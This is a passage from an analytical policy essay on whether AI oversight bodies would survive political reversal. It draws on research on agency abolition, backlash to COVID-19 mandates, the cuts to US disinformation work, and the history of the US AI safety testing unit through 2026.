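Insulation can make a body harder to close, for example by requiring an act of Congress. It can also keep the body's decisions from swinging with each president, which gives Congress less reason to close it. Lewis tested several kinds of insulation on almost the same set of agencies. The table converts his estimates into each feature's effect on an agency's typical lifetime, with the other features held equal.

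| Feature | Typical lifetime compared with agencies without it |
| --- | --- |
| Founding by statute | 1.6 times as long |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 4.1 times |
| Required balance between the parties among its leaders | 3.2 times |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 1.5 times |
| A commission or board in charge instead of one head | Half |
| Regulatory work | 2.6 times |

Of the possible protections, founding by statute has the most evidence behind it, partly because it was common enough to measure well. In Lewis's 2002 estimates, agencies founded by statute had roughly half the risk of abolition at any given time of those founded by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis put the risk at about a third of that for agencies founded by executive order. Kaufman had found no difference, but his sample lacked the short-lived agencies most likely to show one.

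The commission result is surprising because people often recommend commissions to keep politics out. Lewis thinks commissions' reputation for slowness makes them easier targets. The commission structure lengthened an agency's life only in combination with other protections. If we multiply his estimates, a commission whose members have fixed terms would last about three-quarters as long as an ordinary agency under a single head. If it also had a required balance between the parties, it would last about two and a half times as long as the ordinary agency. These numbers are imprecise because only 23 agencies had party balance and only 59 had fixed terms. The fixed-term effect could easily be due to chance.

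Lewis studied insulation from the president, which does little to protect a body from Congress. For example, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which was exempt from White House budget review because it was part of Congress.

A more basic difficulty is that legislators don't hand out protections at random. They may give fixed terms and party balance to the bodies they value most, which would have lasted longer anyway. They could also bias the comparison the other way by protecting the bodies they expect their opponents to attack. Lewis controlled for whether an agency was a regulator, its size and whether the parties shared power when it began, and the protections still mattered. He would have liked to include an agency's support among the people it served, but had no measure of it. A statute is therefore good evidence that a body will last, but somewhat weaker evidence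 that giving a statute to a vulnerable body would save it.

In Britain, the closest equivalents to these protections were a body's purpose and legal form. Regulators were abolished at about half the rate of bodies that represented citizens or consumers. Greasley and Hanretty attribute this to investors, who would trust the government less if it abolished a regulator. Expert bodies were abolished at perhaps three-quarters of the rate of representative ones, but this difference could be chance. Bodies with executive powers or the status of a department were abolished at a little over half the rate of advisory committees. A body that only offers expert advice on AI would therefore be in a considerably riskier group than one that regulates. But ministers announced the abolition of the Audit Commission, a regulator with executive powers, two years after the data end.

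None of these datasets extends beyond 2012, so they don't cover the American closures of 2025, which are a hard test for the protective effect of statutes. Congress had given the aid agency USAID a basis in statute in 1998, but the Trump administration shut it down without a new law. In March 2025 President Trump also ordered seven smaller bodies to cut everything that statutes didn't require. The same month, the Education Department announced that it would lose nearly half its staff, although only Congress could abolish it. A count of official closures would record the department as alive. Carpenter and Lewis left such hollowing-out aside, partly because they considered it rare and thought that an official closure usually followed. If presidents now do it routinely, a founding statute may protect a body's name much better than its work. (How far the law still restrains a president from removing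 the leaders of such bodies is a separate question.)

For most of the period between 1945 and 1984, presidents could send Congress a plan to reorganise agencies, which took effect unless Congress objected in time. Some of the closures in the American data happened under these rules, which no longer exist, so the historical rate may be too high for official closures today and too low for unofficial ones.

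### Who would fight to keep it?

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some major American reforms lasted after Congress passed them while others unravelled. The lasting ones gained protection from outside the institution by changing what companies and other organised groups had to lose. After airline deregulation, carriers built networks around hub airports and new competitors entered the market on the assumption that the government would no longer set fares. The closure of the Civil Aeronautics Board also left the old airlines with no office to ask for protection. Bringing back the earlier system would have meant rebuilding an agency and disrupting an industry that had reorganised.

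The tax reform of 1986 had no such defenders. Congress removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, which gave most taxpayers a small benefit that few would organise to defend. Each tax break mattered far more to the group that wanted it, and Congress gradually granted new ones. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged better-off retirees for it. Many of them already had similar cover through former employers, and they protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

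His later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), covers this second kind of failure, in which a policy provokes opponents to organise against it. Backlash is more likely when a policy imposes visible losses on people who can organise, or seems to threaten a group's standing, and its benefits come too late or are spread too thinly to create defenders. The 2010 health reform known as Obamacare gained defenders in time. Anger at the law helped Republicans win the House that year. By 2017 they held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but about 20 million people had gained insurance, and repeal failed in the Senate. Congress then cut the penalty for going uninsured, the law's most unpopular part, to zero and left most of the rest in place.

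Unlike the survival studies, these case studies can't give a rate, because Patashnik chose which reforms to include. They suggest why a protective statute sometimes isn't enough, and they fit the history of the Office of Technology Assessment, whose readers liked its reports but didn't need them to do their jobs. Model testing may have a similar weakness, because the public benefits from it mostly through accidents that don't happen. AI companies feel the burden directly, though a company that has built its release process around outside tests, or sells to customers who insist on them, could also lose if the tests were abolished.

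If a government closed its testing body and developers spent several years building products and setting schedules without it, those developers would have as much reason to resist its return as the airlines had to resist the return of government fare-setting.

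## Does resentment of one safety measure spread to others?

The second step of the argument about AI oversight depends partly on whether resentment of one measure, such as an order to withdraw a model, spreads to others, such as testing. The abolition statistics don't show whether it does. The best-measured case of such spillover is public health after COVID-19. In 2020 and 2021, American officials closed schools, required masks and made vaccination a condition of some jobs. The health departments involved also ran measles vaccination programmes, which most people supported.

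Resentment of one safety measure could spread to others if people lose faith in an institution and therefore in everything it recommends. It could also spread if people reject measures that remind them of the one they resent, as some Romanians rejected forecasting after 1989 because it reminded them of central planning. Or politicians and activists could extend their campaign to other measures, whether or not the public has changed its mind.

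### Did mandates put people off other vaccines?

In 2024 Stephen Rains and Adam Richards published a study in PNAS that seemed to show spillover. They compared 19 US states that had required COVID-19 vaccination for certain groups, such as state employees, with 22 states that had banned such requirements. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, they looked at weekly COVID-19 vaccination before and after each mandate, booster uptake from November 2021 to May 2022, and flu vaccination in the 2021–22 season.

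Rains and Richards found no significant change in COVID-19 vaccination after the mandates, though they had too little data to detect a small one. But residents of mandate states were less likely to get boosters and flu vaccines than residents of states that banned vaccine requirements. The gap in booster uptake was larger where fewer people had been willing to get the original vaccine. They concluded that a mandate could make people less willing to get other, voluntary vaccines.

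The result depends on whether the models control for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran them without that control, and every difference changed direction. The table shows the estimated difference between mandate states and ban states.

| Vaccine | With the control | Without the control |
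| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 booster | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu | −0.179 | +0.079 |

If the models use proportions for uptake, which seems likely from the size of the numbers, the original estimate for children's flu vaccination is a gap of about 18 percentage points. That would be a surprisingly large side effect of rules aimed at groups such as state employees.

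The control could mislead. Suppose 60% of residents have had the COVID-19 vaccine in each of two states, one with a mandate and one with a ban. If the mandate led some reluctant people to get vaccinated, residents of the first state were less willing to get vaccinated before the mandate. Fewer of them would get a flu vaccine, even if the mandate put nobody off flu vaccines. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises only if mandates affected COVID-19 vaccination, and there is some evidence that they did. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* links state mandates to a rise of about 3 to 6 percentage points in the share of health workers who had the vaccine.

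Rains and Richards replied with new models that also accounted for attitudes to vaccine requirements in January 2021 and for flu vaccination in 2018–19. They kept the disputed control, and the differences were still negative. Fitzgerald's *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"* (2024) removed that control again, and the differences became positive again, although he had to guess how Rains and Richards had processed some of the data.

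Fitzgerald doesn't claim that mandates encouraged flu vaccination. States that imposed mandates differ in many ways from states that banned them, and the bans may have had their own effects. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* reports that governors' bans on proof-of-vaccine rules increased COVID-19 vaccination. Comparing these states therefore provides almost no evidence for or against spillover.

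Experiments can avoid this problem by deciding at random who faces a mandate. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys and two experiments with 4,629 people in Germany and the United States. Reactance is the urge to resist when somebody restricts one's freedom. When a COVID-19 mandate provoked it, people could become less willing to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures. This is direct evidence of spillover in what people said they would do, but not in what they did.

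*Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports American experiments in which a requirement made people more willing to get the required vaccine, including people prone to reactance. In one experiment, though, people prone to reactance felt less of a duty to get vaccinated when it was required. The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can obey a rule, resent it and then refuse something else that is optional.

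### A German panel

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether opposition lasts. In *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, Schmelz and Bowles (2022) surveyed 2,018 Germans three times between April 2020 and May 2021. They asked how far people would agree to be vaccinated if the government strongly recommended vaccination but left it voluntary, and how far they would agree if the government required it and checked compliance.

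Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5% opposed enforced vaccination in all three. Three-quarters of this second group had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey, so compulsion seems to have bothered most of them more than the vaccine did. Opposition to voluntary vaccination fell from 20.0% to 12.4% over the year, while opposition to enforced vaccination rose from 29.3% to 42.6% in the autumn of 2020 and then fell to 31.6%.

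The effect of a mandate depended heavily on its timing. Early in the campaign, it would have put off many people who were willing to get vaccinated voluntarily. By late July 2021, 73% of German adults had received at least one dose, and a mandate would have won over nearly as many undecided people as it turned into opponents. But Schmelz and Bowles warned that it could still alienate people who had quickly volunteered and would need further doses.

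*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* models how an early loss of volunteers could grow. In the model, people become more willing to get vaccinated as they see others do it. Enforcement reduces the number of initial volunteers, so fewer people follow them, and uptake can stall below the government's target. If officials then force enough of the remaining people to get vaccinated, uptake passes a threshold beyond which conformity raises it without further force.

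Germany had no general COVID-19 vaccine mandate during the surveys, so people were reacting to a hypothetical one. The panel shows that compulsion can create opposition to something people would otherwise accept. Because the questions covered only COVID-19 vaccines, it can't show whether that opposition spreads to other measures. People who distrusted public institutions were more likely to be consistent opponents, but their distrust may have preceded their opposition.

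### Trust and childhood vaccination since the pandemic

The share of Americans who trusted health advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, stayed between 74% and 78% from February 2022 to spring 2025. If the mandates had caused generalised distrust, it should have appeared in these surveys. The share then fell to 50% within a year, according to *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation.

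| Trust the CDC's health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

The largest fall in trust came among Democrats after the Trump administration put new leaders in charge of federal health agencies. In the 2026 poll, 68% of the public thought leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the agencies' recommendations too much. Trust may also have fallen earlier, but the polls wouldn't show it because they started after many of the mandates had begun. Republicans' lower trust in 2025 may be partly a legacy of the pandemic.

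The same polls do suggest that distrust spreads between institutions. Trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66%, and trust in local ones from 82% to 70%, although federal officials don't run either. These declines are about half as large as the decline in trust in the CDC. Some people may have had separate complaints about their state or local department, but distrust of the CDC probably accounts for part of the decline.

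Support for childhood vaccination held up better. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 77% of adults, including majorities in both parties, said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school. In October KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines across party lines, although about half of parents mistakenly believed that spacing vaccines out was healthier.

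Actual vaccination has declined. In the 2019–20 school year, 95.2% of children starting kindergarten had received their measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doses. By 2025–26 it was 92.4%, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). Non-medical exemptions, which parents claim on religious or personal grounds, rose from 1.9% of kindergartners in 2020–21 to 4.0%. These changes are small, but communities generally need more than 95% coverage to stop measles from spreading. The United States had 285 confirmed cases in 2024 and 2,777 in 2026 by late August.

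So a function that needs nearly everyone to take part can suffer badly even if most people still support it. It is much less clear how much of this decline the COVID-19 mandates caused. Politicians and activists have spread doubts about vaccines since then, and at least nine states have made non-medical exemptions easier to get since 2025, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). In Idaho, 17% of kindergartners now have a non-medical exemption, up from 7% in 2019–20. Idaho never had a statewide COVID-19 vaccine mandate, so direct experience of one can't explain the rise there, though residents may have resented federal mandates.

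### Laws that reached beyond COVID-19

State legislators reacted more strongly than the surveys would suggest. Between January 2021 and May 2022 they introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health powers and enacted 191, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023). Sixty-five of the new laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened it. Thirty laws stopped local governments from taking particular measures.

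Many of the new laws were narrow. Arizona and Arkansas, for example, banned governments from requiring COVID-19 vaccines. Others limited government powers over any infectious disease. The table's earlier examples come mostly from the Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022), which opposes such laws, and most of the later ones come from *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026*, a briefing by ASTHO, the association of state health officials.

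| State | Year | Limit that reaches beyond COVID-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | 2021 | Legislators can cancel the health department's orders on any contagious disease. Local boards can quarantine only people with a diagnosis or direct contact |
| Montana | 2021 | Most employers can't require any vaccine |
| Indiana | 2021 | Local politicians must approve the appointment of health officers and the enforcement of their orders |
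| Kansas | 2025 | Local health officers can't limit public gatherings |
| Utah | 2025 | Health departments lose the power to issue certain emergency orders, such as bans on gatherings |
| Idaho | 2025 | Governments, businesses and schools can't require most medical interventions |

Organised groups helped spread these limits. KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* found that a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a corporate-backed conservative group, appeared to have inspired dozens of state bills.

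Idaho shows the steps in more detail. In 2023 it passed the Coronavirus Stop Act. Leslie Manookian, an activist and homeopath, then came up with a much broader bill, according to ProPublica. It would have stopped schools from sending unvaccinated children home during a measles outbreak. The governor vetoed one version, then a week later signed another that referred to existing health and school codes, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Idaho becomes 1st state to limit vaccine mandates* reports. The final law still covers any procedure, drug or device that diagnoses, prevents or treats disease, according to Healthbeat's *Idaho’s Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025).

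A law aimed at one safety measure can also block others by accident. In 1989, during the AIDS crisis, Oregon passed a law to stop employers from requiring health workers to get an HIV vaccine if one became available. The law also kept the state from requiring its health workers to get the COVID-19 vaccine 32 years later. One of its sponsors, Wayne Fawbush, told KFF Health News that he wouldn't have pushed it through if he had known.

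Limiting an agency's power to enforce rules can also reduce the information it receives. After Indiana let county politicians overturn health orders, people in Ripley County immediately stopped calling the public health officer, David Welsh, to report violations of COVID-19 rules. An office that collects AI incident reports might also receive fewer of them if people thought it could no longer act on them.

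There is a reasonable case for some of these laws. Officials had used very broad powers with few time limits, and legislators who discovered this had good reason to limit those powers for every disease. James Hodge, a public health lawyer at Arizona State University, told NPR that he was "fine with" the extra accountability for the most restrictive measures (Michigan Public, *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks*, 2026). Some limits also leave the same power with another official. In Kansas, the state health secretary can still order people into isolation or quarantine.

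The campaign has also failed in places. All 50 states still require certain vaccines for school. Florida's leaders wanted their state to be the first to drop some of those requirements, but in April 2026 the Republican speaker of the state House refused to bring the issue to the floor. KFF Health News reports that he worried about children going without vaccines that had worked for decades.

### From one board to a whole field

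The US government's work on disinformation shows more clearly how opponents can extend a fight from one measure to others. On 27 April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The department described it as a working group that would coordinate the department's offices and have no power over anyone's speech. But officials explained it badly, and critics quickly compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department paused the board after three weeks and closed it in August.

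The board had hardly started work, so little was lost. But over the next three years, several organisations with longer records lost their funding or staff, or closed.

| Organisation | Work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Research on online abuse and influence campaigns | Stanford cut most of its staff by June 2024 |
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracking propaganda by foreign states and terrorist groups | Closed in December 2024 after Congress didn't renew it. The department shut its successor in April 2025 |
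| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigating covert foreign influence | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protecting election systems, among other things | Paused election security work and cut funding for a threat-sharing network in early 2025 |

Critics had specific reasons to connect these organisations. Stanford researchers had helped run a project that flagged false election claims to social media companies in 2020, and CISA had forwarded election officials' complaints about posts to the companies. The Global Engagement Center had given a grant to a British group that rated news outlets for disinformation risk, and the American outlets it rated riskiest leaned right. Republicans in Congress investigated all three, and activists and state attorneys general sued.

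The free-speech objection behind this campaign was serious. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat an official's request to remove a post as an order. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote to Congress that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. Officials can also be wrong about what is false. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made, then stopped when the question of its origin reopened. Some civil-liberties groups that had little in common with the Republican critics also objected to the Homeland Security board.

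In 2023 a federal appeals court found that several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that they had standing to sue. It didn't rule on whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

But the cuts went beyond requests to remove posts. They also affected CISA's work helping local officials find security holes in their computer systems, and the threat-sharing network that warned election offices about cyberattacks. An opponent could argue that only ending both kinds of work would restore trust in the agency. Hardly anyone had objected to the technical work, but bundling it with the removal requests exposed it to the cuts.

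The board's failure probably didn't cause all of this. Donald Trump had been angry with CISA since its director contradicted his claims about fraud in the 2020 election, and had disliked investigations of Russian influence for even longer. Public opinion doesn't seem to have driven the cuts either. In a 2023 Pew survey, 55% of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, up from 39% in 2018.

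### Reasons to expect less spread

Research on false alarms suggests that people often forgive them more readily than officials fear. In 1996 many South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether people left for Hurricane Fran two months later.

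False alarms do cause harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. People followed advice less after many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more.

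All of this research concerns repeated warnings about the same danger. It suggests that false alarms reduce trust somewhat without destroying it, and they would presumably reduce trust in an unrelated service even less. Failed warnings about AI may be harder to forgive, because people can't easily see why a predicted AI disaster didn't happen, as they can when a storm turns away.

Public opinion also tends to move in the opposite direction from recent policy changes. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) expresses this as R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of a policy people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they want. Suppose people want AI oversight at level 6 and have level 4, so R is 2. If a strict new regime raises oversight to 9, R becomes −3 and people want less. If the regime's opponents then cut oversight to 2, R becomes 4 and people want more, although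 P* is still 6.

Attitudes to immigration recently followed this pattern. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, after Trump had sharply tightened policy. On this model, a backlash against oversight would weaken once it succeeded. But people can only react to policies they notice. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found weaker reactions on less prominent issues. Voters might notice the end of a ban on AI models but never hear that an incident-reporting office had closed. Even if they wanted the office back, its staff might have left.

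Mass backlash may also be rarer than politicians expect. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin et al., 2016) tested the common belief that advances in gay rights turn people against gay people. Bishin and his colleagues ran experiments and compared opinion before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 marriage rulings, and found no backlash, even among the groups they thought most likely to react. In a later book, they argued that political leaders and organised groups had produced much of what looked like a popular reaction.

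Politicians can easily mistake that reaction for public opinion. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that American politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. A legislator may therefore vote to close a safety agency because they wrongly think most voters hate it.

Still, gay marriage had very little effect on its opponents' daily lives, whereas school closures seriously disrupted many parents' lives. Voters do sometimes punish the party responsible for a policy with visible local drawbacks. Leah Stokes's *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016) found that Ontario's governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in areas near proposed wind turbines. But there was no sign that those voters turned against environmental protection in general.

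### Which mechanism fits which case?

Organised opposition best explains the state laws and the cuts to work on disinformation. In both cases fairly few people chose the new targets, often when polls showed majority support for something close to what they were attacking. Guilt by association probably influenced their choice. CISA's past contact with social media companies made it easier to attack than an agency that had only secured computers.

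Guilt by association may also explain why a minority of parents now refuse older vaccines, though its effect is hard to separate from those of easier exemptions and organised campaigns. The CDC's loss of trust in 2025 and 2026 looks more like generalised distrust, because it extended to state and local health departments. But the people who lost trust were mostly reacting against the new leaders' changes and cuts, and wanted the earlier policies back.

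An AI safety regime could therefore lose useful functions without most voters turning against them. Public support for model testing would do little to protect it if the testers shared an office with an unpopular enforcer and a determined group wanted to abolish both. Organised opponents still need legislators or officials to agree with them, and in Florida a single powerful legislator stopped them. He could point to familiar diseases that vaccines had prevented for decades. Defenders of model testing would have a harder time making that case, because few voters could name an accident it has prevented.

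## Has AI oversight already been through a political reversal?

Federal AI oversight in the United States has been through one political reversal so far. Biden set up much of it by executive order in 2023, the Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal that order, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. This fairly closely matches the fourth step of the argument about discredited regimes, in which new holders of power remove what their predecessors built. But Trump's administration removed only part of the oversight. Government staff kept testing models, and in the summer of 2026 the administration forced a company to withdraw two of them, which Biden's administration had never done.

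### What the 2023 order set up

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. This threshold was about five times the usual outside estimate of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the duty mostly concerned future models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

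The department began demanding reports in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, but never finalized it. The order gave no official the power to stop a release.

Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department created the institute under its own authority, so revoking the order wouldn't automatically close it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the institute to the order, and much of its early work did come from there. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. That autumn it worked with its British counterpart to test one model from each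 company, and published the results. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the year.

### What Trump ended and what he kept

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation. Three days later, he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI.

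The reporting duty ended at once. It's hard to say how much information the government lost, because the quarterly reports had never started and few companies were training models above the computing-power threshold. The duty would also have missed any dangerous model trained below it.

For a few months the institute seemed likely to close too. Its director left in early February. The new vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The same month, reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees on probation. These are recent hires, whom the government can dismiss more easily than established staff, and they made up nearly all of the institute. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people, but in March it removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the goals it set for the institute's outside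 research partners.

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first renaming, which turned the institute into the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the renamed unit kept the job of testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

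In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan also gave CAISI a new job, studying Chinese models, including how far their answers followed the Communist Party's views. By the end of September CAISI had published a critical evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### The change of course in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access to only a limited group of organisations. CIO Dive reports that Mythos upended the White House's thinking and forced it to consider a new role for government in judging such risks.

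In early May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's instructions, according to Axios. This gave it access to models from five major developers, up from two under Biden. The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website without explanation.

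On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order that would have let the government examine the most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Technology executives and some of his advisers thought this was too long, and he refused to sign, saying the order "could have been a blocker". On 2 June he signed a revised version that cut the limit to 30 days.

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as a continuation of voluntary promises that Biden obtained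 from developers in 2023, and notes that the order expressly bars its use to create compulsory licences or permits.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), which calls the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict advanced models. Sobhan reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. So within a year and a half of revoking a duty to report test results, the administration was deciding who could use particular models.

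CAISI had little say in those decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Anthropic controls as the result of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but there is little sign that its evaluations affected the result. Transformer has a reason to want a stronger CAISI, because its main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. However, its account of who took part relies partly on Politico's reporting.

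### What happened to publication

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. By November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

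That is too broad, because NIST lists several later publications, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and a test of a third, Kimi K3, run jointly with the UK institute. Either the pause was short or it never applied to all of the unit's work.

Two narrower losses are easier to establish. The last dedicated assessment of an American model on NIST's list appears to be the joint test of an OpenAI model in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. CAISI has also reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although studying them was one of its tasks under the administration's own plan. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the commerce secretary in August to explain the change.

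The work on methods continued throughout. In October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents go rogue, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents findings from a May meeting of more than 400 people and proposes updating the government's general guidelines on cyber incidents. In late November the unit published draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model improves what its user can do, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027.

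The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". By 13 October CAISI had taken its current name, CAISSI, which ends in "Super Intelligence". The second renaming was therefore part of a government-wide change in vocabulary and had little to do with the unit itself.

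### Who runs the tests?

The unit's leadership has been much less stable than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason, though Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out. NIST's director has also run the unit since then.

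In November it became public that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The arrangement could make matters worse if it leads the unit to tone down its findings, as critics fear. But ABC News also reports the opposite argument, that a unit closer to the president might gain prominence and money. The Anthropic episode gives that argument some support, because CAISI's formal place inside a standards agency had left it with hardly any influence over the biggest decision in its field. Testing is of little use if nobody in power listens to the results, but outsiders also have less reason to believe those results if the White House controls them.

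The government hasn't published the framework for its voluntary tests either. It was due by 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass.

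The table gives a rough account of each function between Trump's return to office and early December 2026.

| Function | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory reports on training and safety tests | Ended in January 2025. Voluntary access to models since June 2026 | Lost |
| Government tests before release | Agreements with two developers continued, and three more joined in May 2026 | Kept, then expanded |
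| Published assessments of American models | Apparently none since December 2024 | Lost |
| Published assessments of Chinese models | Began in 2025 and continue, reportedly without findings on propaganda | Gained, then weakened |
| Testing methods and guidance | Continued, with more weight on security and less on fairness | Kept |
| Incident reporting | Voluntary practices and a White House demand for reports in October 2026 | New, with no stated penalty |
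| Sharing new models with the UK institute | The administration asked developers not to, then dropped the request in October 2026 | Weakened, then restored |
| Power to restrict a model | First used in June 2026, under export law | New |

Trump's administration ended or weakened mostly the functions that required companies to disclose something or gave the public information about American products. It kept or expanded those that informed the government itself. A count of institutions would not show this change, because the same unit has stayed open throughout.

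### Why did testing survive?

By April 2026 the unit had already survived for 15 months under an administration openly hostile to its original purpose, so Mythos can't be the reason it survived. The security shock helps explain why the White House wanted more testing afterwards. Within two months of Anthropic's announcement, CAISI had three new agreements and the president had signed an order on early access.

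The new name may have helped, because it let Lutnick announce a break with Biden's policy without dismissing the people who did the work. University forecasters in Hungary similarly dropped "planning" from their department's name after communism and survived. But the unit's name and tasks changed at about the same time, so we can't tell how much the new name contributed. It didn't protect the unit from political interference. The White House removed the unit's director and restricted its reports long after "safety" was gone from the name.

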